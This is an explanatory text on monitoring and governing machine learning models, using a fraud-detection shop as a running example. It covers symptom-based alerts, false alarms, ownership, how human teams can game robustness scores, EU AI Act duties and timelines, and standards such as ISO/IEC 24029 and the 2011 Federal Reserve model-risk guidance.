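A data scientist at a lending company told Lina Weichbrodt, a machine learning consultant, that a new monitoring tool produced several alerts a week about changed inputs. Most came from business changes elsewhere in the company or had no known explanation, and the team acted on none of them. Weichbrodt (2023), in *Symptom-based alerting for machine learning*, argues that teams should put the most effort into signs of harm to users and work backwards from there:

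1. Accuracy in live use, where correct answers arrive soon enough, and whatever the people responsible for the business fear most. In a project on rejecting loan applications, that was turning people down unfairly, so the team set an alert for precision below 95%.
2. The distribution of the system's final answers, such as the share of orders it blocks.
3. The inputs, mainly to find the cause once something else has raised an alarm.

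This order reduces noise, because a changed input often has no effect on the model's answers. It suits a food delivery company better than the shop, because the company learns the true delivery time within about an hour. Missed fraud, the shop's most important symptom, takes 60 days to appear, so the shop has more reason to check a few critical inputs directly. Weichbrodt encountered a fraud model that failed silently when an input changed from seconds to milliseconds. A simple range check would catch that at once, with hardly any false alarms.

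Even a short list of measures produces some false alarms. The shop's page has 12 limits. If each had a 3% chance of a false alarm in a month, the shop would get about one every three months, which is tolerable. With 200 such limits, it would get about six a month, and staff would soon ignore the alarms.

Google recommends replaying a proposed limit against past data to see which incidents it would have caught and how often it would have alerted people unnecessarily. The shop could do this for every alert that nobody has acted on for six months, then remove those that would not have helped in any past incident. It should keep an alert for a rare disaster even if the alert has never gone off, and test it in a drill.

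### Unclear ownership

Thirty of the sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed report unclear responsibilities or missing skills, and ten address the problem, mostly with simpler tools and documentation. Making a dashboard easier to read does not establish who is responsible for responding to alerts at night.

Booking.com assigned an owning team to every system, but some teams had inherited systems automatically and did not know it. Others had no machine learning specialist or had not planned any time for maintenance, and in some cases ownership had passed to a senior manager without the technical background. Castelli and colleagues trace much of this to the company's old records, which listed owners for models but not for the systems around them. Product directors had to reallocate the work.

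The shop divides responsibility in the same way. Its data scientists own the fraud model, another team owns the customer accounts that supply the account age, and finance receives the chargebacks. When recall falls, the alarm goes to people who may be unable to repair the account-age feed. Naveed and colleagues recommend naming who investigates each alert, who may change its settings, who may approve a response, and who coordinates when several teams are involved.

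An owner also needs authority. Google recommends that the owner of an objective be someone who can make tradeoffs between new features and reliability. In a small company, this may be the chief technology officer. At the shop, the engineer on call must be allowed to switch to the simple rules at three in the morning, even though those rules may turn away more good customers.

### Scores that become targets

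A measure works partly because nobody has a reason to distort it. Once a team's standing depends on the number, the team can improve it without improving the system. Booking.com sends department leaders monthly reports that compare their systems with the company average. Castelli and colleagues note that these reports serve as an implicit leaderboard and motivated teams to close gaps. Castelli and colleagues report no cheating, but the same incentive rewards a team for meeting a requirement with as little effort as possible.

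The damage can happen without anyone being dishonest. Suppose the shop's managers demand a recall of 95%. The developers could reach it by blocking orders more readily, which would raise the share of good orders wrongly blocked from 0.5% to 2%. The shop would save $17,500 a month in stolen goods and lose about $448,000 in margin on good orders. The page of measures makes this harder to do, because the share of approved orders would immediately fall below its limit.

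Teams can also influence the results of robustness tests. In the earlier example, recall ranged from 20% to 85% depending on which type of fraud the shop left out of training, so a team can largely determine the result by choosing which type to leave out. A team can also repeat a test until the model passes. A model that truly catches 48% of unfamiliar fraud has roughly a 22% chance of reaching a 50% pass mark on a set of 400 cases. With five fresh sets, the chance of at least one pass is about 70%.

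Coverage scores are even easier to inflate. A unit test can run every line of code without checking the answer, and a monthly evaluation can reuse old cases. Uber gives teams full credit for running their own experiments instead of its standard shadow deployments. This avoids duplicate work, but the value of the credit depends on how good those experiments are.

Setting fair thresholds is also difficult. Teams at Booking.com criticised some requirements as arbitrary and too strict. The company justified its thresholds by citing industry standards or the spread of values among its own systems, and relaxed some requirements. A threshold based on a company's own systems reflects what is usual there, so if most of its models are fragile, an average one will pass.

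The shop could let people outside the development team choose the stress tests and keep the cases secret until the model is final. It should log every run, including failures, and occasionally test a type of fraud that is not listed on the page. It should also keep bonuses separate from these scores. Thurgood's policy is explicitly not a punishment for missed objectives, and a team that expects punishment has a reason to classify errors as somebody else's.

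### Duties under the EU AI Act

Measuring robustness will be a legal duty for some systems. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must include the accuracy level and the measures used to assess it in the instructions for use. Article 72 requires them to collect and analyse data on the system's performance in use, under a written monitoring plan. A stress test before release would help providers meet Article 15, and a page of measures like the shop's would help them meet Article 72.

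The shop's fraud model is probably not high-risk, because the act lists systems that judge people's creditworthiness but exempts those that detect financial fraud. A bank that uses a model to decide whether to lend to individuals would have to comply.

The EU postponed the high-risk rules in 2026 through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the official text, the amendment entered into force on 27 July. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October, gives these dates:

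| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the act, with enforcement of the rules already in force |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk systems in the uses that Annex III lists, such as credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate |

The date Article 72 starts to apply is less certain for some products. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists the monitoring duty as having applied since 2 August 2026 to providers of high-risk AI in certain regulated products. That would be two years before the general date for such systems, so a manufacturer should check the amended law before relying on 2028.

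Technical standards are meant to spell out what "appropriate" means. A company that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the act that the standard covers. The European Parliament reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the others are still in development. Until the standard on accuracy and robustness is ready, companies have to choose and defend their own tests.

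### International standards and bank supervision

ISO/IEC 24029 is an international series on assessing the robustness of neural networks. The first part, from 2021, gives an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods. The second, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods, which give mathematical guarantees similar to certified robustness. The series does not specify how much robustness a company needs, and it does not cover a fraud model built from decision trees.

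In its voluntary risk management framework, NIST asks organisations to measure the risks of their AI systems and assign responsibility for those risks, but lets organisations choose their own measures and limits.

In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance to banks on model risk, covering statistical models of every kind. It asked banks to show that a model was accurate, robust and stable, to examine its behaviour over a range of inputs, and to compare its forecasts with actual outcomes once it was in use. It also called for validation by people who were independent of the model's developers and users and had enough standing in the bank to have their objections heard.
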